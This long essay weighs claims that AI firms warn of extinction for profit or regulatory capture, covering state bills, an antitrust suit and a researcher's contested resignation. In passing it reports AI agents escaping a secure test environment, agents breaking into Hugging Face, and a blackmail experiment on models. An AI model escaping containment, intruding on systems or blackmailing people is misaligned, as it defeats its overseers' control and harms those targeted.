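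It is harder to find out who controls Build American AI. Its executive director, Nathan Leamer, told Transformer in May 2026 that four entities were funding him and that "OpenAI is just one of them". OpenAI denies giving the group any money, and Leading the Future says neither it nor its affiliates have ever received funding from the company. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to the super PAC, which OpenAI describes as a personal donation. Build American AI does not have to disclose its donors, so outsiders can't check which account is correct.

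## The claim that AI companies warn of danger for profit

On October 14, 2025, a month before he blamed donors for Americans' distrust of AI, David Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held the company "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. He was replying to Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who had just shared an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Amodei published a rebuttal within a week,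 and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, also defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

### Three motives, and who alleges them

Companies rarely tell the public that their own product might kill everyone, so people look for a commercial reason. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, listed three in October 2026 before arguing against all of them:

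- Advertising: an AI clever enough to exterminate humanity must be clever enough to run a customer's business.
- Distraction: newspapers that write about extinction have less space for plagiarism, water use and other present harms.
- Regulatory capture: if AI is too dangerous for most people to build, governments may leave it to a few big, well-connected companies.

Critics on the left made the advertising and distraction arguments first. In a 2023 essay for Scientific American, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna urged readers to focus on real harm instead of "end-of-humanity hype". *Nature* made a similar argument in an editorial that year: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it.

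The capture argument has supporters on both sides. Deborah Raji's worry about licences, in the Politico story of 2023, was partly about capture. On the right, Sacks, Senator Ted Cruz and Vice President JD Vance have made versions of the argument. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, also supports it. He now runs a $3 billion AI company, so he too has a commercial interest in the dispute.

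The three stories predict different behaviour. A company that wants to distract lawmakers should resist binding rules on what it does now, while one that wants to capture regulation should ask for such rules and try to shape them. A company that warns of danger as advertising should do so most when it needs customers or investors, but this motive doesn't predict its position on rules. One company could have all three motives, but if someone cites opposition to a law as proof of distraction and support for a law as proof of capture, nothing the company does could contradict their theory.

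### How capture works

Britain's Factory Acts are a useful example because they clearly helped some of the people they protected. In 1833 Parliament barred most textile mills from employing children under nine and limited the hours of older children. In 1977 the economist Howard Marvel argued that the law had benefited the owners of large steam-powered mills. Smaller rural mills often ran on water power. They relied more on children and worked very long days to make up for time lost when the streams ran low, so the limits raised their costs more than those of the steam mills. As the small mills produced less, the price of yarn rose, and the steam mills earned more from the higher price than the rules cost them.

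Thirty years later some large employers asked for regulation. In 1863 twenty-six Staffordshire pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned for a law on child labour in their trade. In the petition, which Karl Marx quoted in *Capital*, they wrote that they deplored the evils but that competition made it impossible for manufacturers to prevent them by agreement. Parliament extended the Factory Acts to potteries the next year. The law protected children whether the owners were ashamed of the conditions, wanted to impose the same costs on their competitors, or both.

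AI rules could work the same way, because much of the cost of testing and documentation is fixed. In a hypothetical case where compliance costs every developer $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of it, and a startup with $20 million would spend 25 percent. A threshold that exempts small developers removes most of this difference, so a bill's exemptions are better evidence about capture than its supporters' speeches.

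Advocates of AI regulation have sometimes neglected the problem of regulatory capture. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who shares many of their fears, commented under the forum post *AI regulation is unsafe* that advocates had not thought much about how capture might make the danger worse. According to Longterm Wiki, a 2025 article in the journal *AI & Society* argued that safety rules are particularly open to capture. One likely reason is that only the largest companies fully understand the systems, so regulators need their help to write the rules.

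### Scott Alexander's rebuttal

Alexander thinks most debates about AI are hard to settle but that this one isn't. He wrote that all three stories are "clearly false" and gave three reasons.

His first point is that experts without ties to the big companies are as worried as those with them. He cites Bengio, as well as Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger. He also cites people who gave up jobs in the industry. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a research nonprofit and later estimated a 50 percent chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level. Daniel Kokotajlo left in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, even though this could have cost him $2 million in equity. Jacob Coxon gave up equity when he left Anthropic in September 2026.

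Alexander writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio "was affiliated with a major AI company", but Hinton had worked at Google for a decade. Alexander's argument still holds, since Hinton left the job to speak freely, the opposite of what someone warning on Google's behalf would do.

The broader evidence is a survey led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016. Alexander reports that of 1,580 researchers, over half gave at least a 10 percent chance to human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and that 72 percent wanted more priority for safety research. These figures match the account in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian business site's report on the survey, which adds several details:

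- Grace's team invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses who had published in six leading venues, and about 10 percent answered.
- The "over half" is 51 percent of the 1,489 people who answered one of three versions of the question. Their average estimate was 18.2 percent, and 26 percent of them gave at least a 25 percent chance.
- The team collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026.

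In the previous round, in 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance, depending on how the question was worded. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to that survey's framing. The low response rate matters too, because worried people may be keener to answer. If researchers who see at least a 10 percent chance were twice as likely to reply as the rest, the true share would be about 34 percent instead of 51. That would still be about a third of the field, far too many people for an advertising campaign to explain the concern.

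The survey gives weaker support to the claim that independent experts are *just as* concerned as company staff. Grace's team thinks it probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less in those venues, which makes it a poor comparison of the two groups. The respondents also did not agree with the companies about what to do. Asked what pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose faster than now, 34 percent slower and 29 percent the current pace. More respondents worried about false information (83 percent) than about powerful AI with badly set goals (46 percent). In a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also reports, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern.

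Alexander's second reason is that the company leaders expressed the same fear before they had companies. Amodei discussed the risk at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky in October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he hoped to get competing AI developers to cooperate on safety. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's founding, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. Alexander is slightly wrong that Musk had no business ventures in AI before then, because Musk had already invested in DeepMind, by his own account to keep an eye on it.

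These dates are strong evidence that the companies did not invent the fear, but weaker evidence about how they use it now. Alexander retells an episode from the New Yorker that suggests fear of AI and the pursuit of profit were both present at OpenAI from early on. In 2017, Page Hedley, a lawyer whom Amodei had hired as a policy adviser, proposed that AI laboratories form a coalition to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race. According to Hedley, Greg Brockman kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

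His third reason is that the plots, if they were real, "would be incredibly dumb". A company that calls its product a threat to humanity gives voters a reason to want it banned, and gives regulators and opposing lawyers statements to quote. The plan works only if the government trusts the company more than its competitors. But executives sometimes adopt foolish strategies, so this reason is weaker than the other two unless the companies' conduct supports it.

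### Which executives warn

In Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (December 2024), the journalist Garrison Lovely found that Musk was the only current leader of a big technology firm who said outright that AI could end humanity. Most of the others dismissed the idea or avoided it. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms at the time. If fear of extinction were good for business, their leaders should have been spreading it, since they had the most to gain.

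| Executive | Company | Public position |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | Had never worried about AI, which he compared to a microwave oven (2023) |
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | "Not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon (2023) |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | Called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid (2016) |
| Jeff Bezos | Amazon | Called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" (2018) |
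| Kevin Scott | Microsoft | Signed the 2023 extinction statement as technology chief |
| Sundar Pichai | Google | Said that humanity might "at some point" lose control of the technology (2023) |

Huang is the strongest example, because he mostly played the danger down even though hardly anyone had gained more from excitement about AI. Nvidia's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. Huang did acknowledge concerns about "doomsday AIs" at one speaking event, and said no AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop. According to a book by the journalist Cade Metz that Lovely cites, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook were endangering the world, so in 2014 he invited Musk to a meeting to persuade him to tone down his warnings.

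This is good evidence against a plot by the technology industry as a whole, but it is less decisive about OpenAI and Anthropic. A company with a huge existing business has more to lose from a frightened public than a young one looking for investors, so the established companies might stay quiet while the newer ones exaggerated the danger. Lovely replies that the newer companies also became more optimistic as they grew. In September 2024 Altman published an essay about the coming age of intelligence that did not mention extinction, and in October Amodei published a 14,000-word essay about how well things could go.

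That trend has since reversed. Both men called for a slowdown in 2026, when their companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. If the warnings were advertising, loud claims about powerful products would be expected at that time. But OpenAI then postponed its listing while it continued its safety work, which a company seeking the highest price for its shares would be unlikely to do. In late September, after its agents again escaped from a secure test environment, OpenAI also said it was pausing training for the second time, according to a headline in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

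Palisade Research published interviews about extinction with current and former employees of the big AI laboratories, most of whom had already left. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz says that the companies, especially Anthropic, discourage current staff from talking about extinction, and that a company using fear of it as marketing would encourage them to. But I expect that most large companies restrict what their staff say in public, including companies whose executives discuss the same subject in speeches.

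### What the companies did about regulation

California's Senate Bill 1047 was the first serious American attempt at binding rules for advanced AI. The 2024 bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe. Lovely notes that Google, OpenAI and Meta fought the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Newsom vetoed it that September.

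If the big companies had been working together to capture regulation, it would be strange for them to oppose this bill, since its threshold would have spared almost every startup. Their opposition fits the distraction story better. Altman asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license powerful AI systems, and fifteen months later OpenAI opposed this bill. OpenAI said it preferred federal rules, which is a respectable position, but a company that wanted credit for favouring regulation without having to obey any would have done the same.

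Anthropic's support for Senate Bill 53 is the better test of Sacks's allegation. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, two weeks before Sacks's post. It requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the startups Sacks was defending are exempt from them. A company trying to crush small rivals would have wanted a much lower threshold.

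Two points still support Sacks's argument. Anthropic had been publishing a safety plan since 2023, so the law changed little for it and mainly bound competitors that might have stopped publishing theirs. Sacks also complained about many state laws, not just this one. If fifty states write different rules, a startup's legal bills rise even if each rule is mild. Anthropic said when it endorsed the bill that it would prefer a federal standard, but that AI would keep advancing while Washington tried to agree on one.

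In June 2026 the government intervened, and Anthropic suffered most. Early that month the company had called for a coordinated way to slow down. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force it to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers regained access on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

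A company would not plan to lose its best products for nineteen days. The loss supports Alexander's view that a capture plot would backfire, though it doesn't rule out a plot that failed. Critics also have reason to worry about the arrangement, because when officials decide informally which models may go on sale, companies with good connections in Washington have an advantage, and startups without them may wait longer.

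### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The distraction claim is about an effect as well as a motive, and researchers can test the effect. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. They assigned participants either to a control group that read nothing or to read five news headlines, with short introductions, on one of three themes: AI as a threat to humanity, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups differed in content but not in tone.

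Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the average ratings of people who had read the extinction headlines differed from those of the control group. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for the large number of hypotheses.

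| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not measured | +0.25* |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading about extinction made people somewhat more worried about extinction. If it had also distracted them from immediate harms, the other three rows would be clearly negative, but most are positive. The exception is a drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance (adjusted P = 0.051; the usual limit is 0.05). Study 3, with 4,800 participants, did not reproduce it. Every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

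The experiment cannot rule out distraction in other settings. Participants saw only five headlines in one sitting, and they were members of the public, while the critics worry mainly about legislators, editors and research funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, draws the same distinction. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

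*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical article, disputes the causal claims behind the distraction argument, including the claim that talk of extinction increases excitement and investment. It argues that a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, and that fast development then made more people worry about extinction. The article concedes that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could distract from present harms, which fits what several companies did over Senate Bill 1047.

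### Sincere fear and commercial advantage

A better argument than accusing executives of lying is that someone can sincerely believe AI may destroy the world, conclude that careful people should build it first, and get very rich by doing so. Altman reasoned along similar lines in a 2015 blog post. He wanted regulation that "would slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and ten months later he helped found a company that he presumably counted among the good guys.

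Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made the argument against Alexander himself in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Alexander opposes the idea that worried employees should quit at once and raise the alarm. He wants to leave room for a plan in which responsible companies develop AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it only when less careful rivals are about to catch up. Buterin compares this plan with the openly nationalistic wish to win the AI race and argues that the two are the same in practice, since in both the speaker's own side accelerates because the other side is dangerous. He accepts that Alexander is sincere but objects that a sincere fear can justify what a greedy company would do anyway.

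Business interests can also influence which dangers a company emphasises. A reader commenting on Lovely's article quotes a study of Microsoft's position on open-source AI. GitHub, which Microsoft owns and which depends on open-source programmers, lobbied against regulating open models. OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested heavily, argued that models above a certain power should not be open. Each position suited the company that took it, and Microsoft stood to gain from both.

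Some safety research is also openly meant to persuade. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the company's blackmail experiment was meant to produce something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Car-safety laboratories film crash tests for much the same reason. But lawmakers who hear about the experiment should also learn that researchers built the scenario to be striking, and ask how often models behave that way in ordinary use.

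SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, one of the employees Palisade interviewed, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. The same caution applies to donors such as Tallinn and Moskovitz, who invested in Anthropic, and is a reason to rely more on people without a financial stake.

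A rule can also favour large companies even if its supporters are sincere and don't intend it to. Matthew Petti, writing in Reason from a libertarian point of view, argues in *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that concentrate AI in fewer hands and make it less transparent. Legislators can guard against this by exempting small developers, letting independent researchers inspect models, and not letting companies write the tests they must pass.

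### The antitrust lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay on slowing down, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They hope to represent all paying subscribers in the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this makes subscriptions worth less. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with Amodei on the day the essay appeared. They also cite the July statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which company employees signed.

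The plaintiffs do not think the danger is fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. They accept that a company may slow down on its own, and Fortune reported that they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation. They object to rivals who "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

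The Sherman Act of 1890, an American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, including those announced in public. A good motive is not necessarily a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger.

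The plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Saying similar things, or even acting alike, does not necessarily amount to one, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that parallel conduct alone is not enough to sustain a case. A judge could see the events of September 12 as an offer and three acceptances, or as four executives giving their opinions. The subscribers would also have to show that the alleged deal slowed the companies down and that customers lost something as a result.

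Amodei anticipated this problem, writing in the essay that the government should at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. Amodei's public request is hard to reconcile with a secret plot, but it suggests he thought some of the conversations he wanted might be illegal without a waiver.

Later proposals raise the question more sharply because they are more specific. On November 30 Altman and Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and that each company show adequate safeguards before passing one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. An agreement among competitors to cap the quality of their products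 is much closer to what antitrust law forbids than an exchange of approving posts on one afternoon.

Four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. He also criticised the measure, which he thought missed much of what makes a model capable, was easy to manipulate, and would push companies towards training methods it did not capture. Rivals who exchange sensitive technical data in private can strengthen a case against themselves. Publishing the figures, as Kaplan did, reduces that risk.

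Whether such limits would protect the leading companies depends on their design. A cap on ability would hold back the leaders first and give smaller rivals time to catch up, which is the opposite of regulatory capture. But if only a company with hundreds of safety staff could prove that its safeguards were adequate, the leaders would be able to move past each limit while smaller rivals could not.

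Most of the antitrust problem would go away if a government set the limits itself. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the alternatives in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators. A company that stopped on its own would need neither. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind and puts the chance of extinction at about half, told Reuters that any of the companies could simply stop, and that they exaggerate how far the race is a coordination problem.

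## The Jacob Coxon resignation, September 2026

Four days before Amodei published his essay on slowing down, one of his researchers, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned. Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On September 8, 2026, he wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

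Within a day, critics called the resignation a staged publicity operation. They had better evidence than Fournier or Greenfield had for their theories. Coxon had arranged part of the publicity in advance, and Pirate Wires, a technology and politics publication, later reported that a publicity firm had been booking his interviews.

According to the Turkish translation of the thread in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the risks. People at Anthropic understood them well, he wrote, but kept building the technology because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first. He was hopeful about agreements between American laboratories, which he thought the attack on Hugging Face had made easier to reach. He was less hopeful about avoiding a global race, which might require a temporary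 ban on improving what models can do.

### September 8 and after

The times below are Eastern and come from *Follow the Power*, a newsletter article by Amuse on X that sides with David Sacks. Readers can check them against the timestamps on the X posts.

- 7:46 p.m., September 8: The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story about Coxon's resignation.
- 8:04 p.m.: Coxon posted his thread from an account with almost no history.
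- By about 8:19 p.m.: Nathan Calvin of Encode, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had shared the thread.
- About 8:31 p.m.: Max Nadeau, who works on AI safety at Coefficient Giving, became the 14th person to share it with a comment.
- 9:27 p.m.: Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, endorsed the warning.
- September 9: The thread passed 100 million views, and Coxon gave an interview to Bret Baier of Fox News.
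- September 12: Amodei published his essay, and Altman and Musk agreed with it.
- September 24: Pirate Wires published its report on the publicity firm.

Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, so endorsing Coxon's account was riskier for him than for a stranger. Stanciuc (2026) reported the next morning, in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, that Hubinger had replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger also put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, posted a supporting thread, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. A third, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

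Coxon accused people in the industry of hiding their fear, which is the reverse of what Hohmann and Adams allege. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes a passage in which he wrote that executives and senior researchers choose careful words in the press "to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. If he is right, the companies' public statements make the danger sound smaller than their leaders think it is.

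### Where the accounts conflict

Reports differed widely on how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic. The headline of a Fortune story by Huamani (2026) gave three years, but the article gave that as his total time at both companies, as Coxon had. The conservative website Townhall (2026) reported less than two months, citing a post by the commentator Jordan Schachtel, who had traced a photograph of Coxon to a machine-learning conference on July 8.

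The best-supported figure for Coxon's time at Anthropic is four months, which he gave himself in Axios' *Scoop*. Anthropic employees must stay six months before any of their equity vests (becomes theirs to keep), and he said he left two months short. A photograph may show where someone was in July, but it is weaker evidence of a starting date than the person's own statement, which others at the company could easily contradict. The difference also matters less than those arguing about it suggested, because on either figure he left before his equity vested.

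Published figures for the thread's reach differ because they were taken at different times as the view count rose. Huamani (2026) wrote in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Axios reported over 115 million, and Amuse on X gave 123 million after 24 hours. By late September the count had passed 170 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. X counts views, and one person can view a post several times, so the number of people reached was smaller.

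Townhall wrote that three advocates "hit 'repost'" on Coxon's post within 15 minutes. Amuse on X more exactly describes these shares as the first three quote-posts (shares with a comment), two of which came within 10 minutes. It doubts that three professional advocates could each have happened to be watching a dormant account on a Tuesday evening. They could have found the post without watching the account, since the Journal's story had been online for 18 minutes and anyone who read it could have searched X for Coxon's name. Advance notice is still the more likely explanation for at least some of the shares, because advocates of a cause commonly tell each other when news is coming.

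### Why this warning travelled so far

Other people had resigned with similar warnings and drawn far less attention. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the view counts. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", in a post that got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril", which got about 1 million views in 48 hours. Advocacy groups existed in both cases and presumably wanted those warnings to spread too, so an organised network can't fully explain Coxon's hundred million views.

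Coxon's warning followed other news about AI risk. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. The Journal's exclusive, which the Greek newspaper To Vima reprinted, mentions several other events from the preceding days. Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Altman had warned Group of 20 officials that things would go "very wrong with cybersecurity" without urgent action. Two days before Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a coordinated slowdown. Lichtenberg adds that a majority of Americans had turned against data centres earlier in the year, so a warning about the companies that build them found a more receptive audience than it would have in 2023.

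Lichtenberg also cites the theory of availability cascades, developed by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible when they keep hearing it, which makes them more likely to repeat it, so others hear it more often. This works equally well for true and false claims, so the size of the response is not evidence that Coxon was right. Nor is it evidence of a staged campaign, because a cascade can grow very large from a small start.

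### How the charge of staging spread

On September 9, Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates nonprofits, posted a thread saying Coxon's post looked like the start of "a VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to win support for Democrats who wanted to regulate AI "into oblivion". He pointed to the Journal's exclusive, the new account and the quick shares by advocates. Elon Musk, who owns X, said he could not recall another post from such a new and inactive account getting that kind of reception. X has the data that would show whether fake accounts had driven the numbers, and evidence of that would have been more informative than Musk's surprise. Three days later, Musk agreed with Amodei's call to slow down.

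Sacks recounted the events on *All-In*, a podcast he co-hosts, and asked what Coxon had revealed. Coxon had released no internal document and revealed no hidden incident. When WIRED asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered, "No, not yet." Sacks was right that the warning was mainly a forecast, and Coxon has said much the same. In a Journal profile, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he rejects the word "whistleblower" because he disclosed no company secrets and only repeated in public what researchers discuss among themselves. Newspapers and supporters had called him a whistleblower, and critics then faulted him for not being one.

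Townhall collected most of the claims from X in one article. It added that AI fearmongering had become "a genius marketing tactic" for the companies, but conceded that none of the evidence necessarily disproved Coxon's claims. Breitbart, another conservative site, reported the opposite of his remark that many people at OpenAI had not taken in the stakes. ZeroHedge, a financial blog, used the word "psyop" in a headline, and a French blog spread the accusation further by publishing a translated transcript.

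By then the accusers disagreed about who was supposed to benefit. Thayer claimed Democrats would gain support for rules that would crush the industry. Townhall suggested AI companies would get free advertising. The Journal's profile describes another version, popular with supporters of fast AI development, in which the aim was global regulation that would favour the biggest companies. Amuse on X focused on the donors, pointing out that Jaan Tallinn funds two of the groups that shared the thread and was an early investor in Anthropic. It admits that no document shows Tallinn directing a post.

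Some of the interests that a campaign could serve conflict with each other. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and, the Journal reported, hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion. Rules that regulated AI "into oblivion" would have ruined that plan. The theory about Democrats also fits poorly with the response. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who has accused AI companies of seeking regulatory capture, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days.

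Pirate Wires then made a narrower accusation that its reporters had investigated. It announced on X that DEY., "a PR firm representing many of the most prominent AI safetyists", was booking Coxon's interviews (reposted on the Free Republic forum by SmokingJoe, 2026, in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*). The announcement ended by arguing that the public should know "who, exactly, is behind it". That wording assumes that somebody besides Coxon was behind the warning, which goes beyond what the reporters had found. They did not dispute his sincerity or challenge what he had written about AI.

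### What is documented, and what Coxon denied

Three facts support the suspicion of planning, though the evidence for each differs:

- Coxon briefed the Journal before he posted. The exclusive contains an interview with him and never mentions the thread, so the paper had probably finished it beforehand.
- In 2022 he reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship for work on the long-term future from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The figure comes from the Capital Research Center's reading of the foundation's filings.
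- DEY. reportedly arranged media appearances for him. Pirate Wires spoke to two people familiar with the matter and reviewed an email in which the firm sought to book him for an interview on September 9.

The briefing is ordinary practice. Under an embargo, a journalist gets a story early and agrees not to publish before a set time, so the newspaper can check facts and the source can speak when the story appears. Amuse on X infers that the Journal accidentally broke an embargo when it published 18 minutes before the thread. That is plausible, but the paper and Coxon may have agreed only on an approximate time. Either way, Coxon could have arranged this himself with one email to a reporter.

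The email about DEY. is harder to interpret. It shows that the firm was working on Coxon's behalf around the day after his post, when any newly famous person might accept help with a flood of requests. On its own, it does not show that DEY. had a part in the resignation or the thread. Separately, one source with direct knowledge told Pirate Wires that DEY. had booked Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement. If so, someone at the firm probably knew about the announcement beforehand. But the firm has advised Soares's institute, so it had reasons to book him anyway, and the claim depends on one anonymous person.

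Asianet Newsable's list of DEY.'s clients includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, but also Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who has criticised the preoccupation with extinction for years. That looks more like the client list of a commercial firm that specialises in AI than of an arm of the safety groups. Such a firm could still run a campaign for one of its clients, so it would be more informative to know who paid for the work on Coxon's interviews, if anyone did.

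Coxon's denial came before the report. On Fox News, Baier asked whether he had worked with "any third parties as far as this whistleblowing and coming out", and Coxon replied, "Not at all." The question covers both his decision to resign and the way he announced it. In the Journal's profile, he said he had decided to leave on his own and had then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community, some of whom quickly amplified his statements. This account is consistent with his denial if he thought Baier was asking about the decision, but not with the denial as most viewers would have understood it, since "coming out" plainly includes the announcement.

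Neither Coxon nor DEY. immediately responded to Pirate Wires' request for comment. Coxon's remark about seeking advice was not a response to the Pirate Wires story, because the profile appeared first.

### Ben Goertzel's case

The two most useful critiques came from people who work on AI and do not think anyone invented the fear. Ben Goertzel has spent decades trying to build artificial general intelligence and disagrees with the movement that wants to slow it down. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), he describes taking the story more or less at face value until his son looked into the details.

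Goertzel disputes the popular account, in which a programmer suddenly becomes frightened by his own work. He argues that Coxon already held these beliefs before he worked on frontier models. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds. The scholarship followed in 2022. Goertzel also cites advice from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation linked to effective altruism, that talented people should take jobs at leading AI companies and change them from within. In his view, Coxon followed that path, then chose his moment and used his network's media skills, though Goertzel calls the belief itself "heartfelt".

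He acknowledges that the exact scholarship figure is "online gossip at this point" because the records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public, but says the programme certainly existed. He also points to Coxon's plans. In a TIME interview, which The Bhutanese reprinted, Coxon said that the AI Futures Project inspired him and that he hoped to do similar work, telling people "what the world will look like".

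Given his early ties, Coxon was probably worried before he joined Anthropic, so his fear in 2026 is weaker evidence about what he saw there. If a sceptic had joined and left in fear, the change of mind would suggest that something inside the company was very alarming. Readers of Coxon's thread would not have known about his early ties, because he introduced himself as a researcher with three years at the two companies and did not mention the scholarship.

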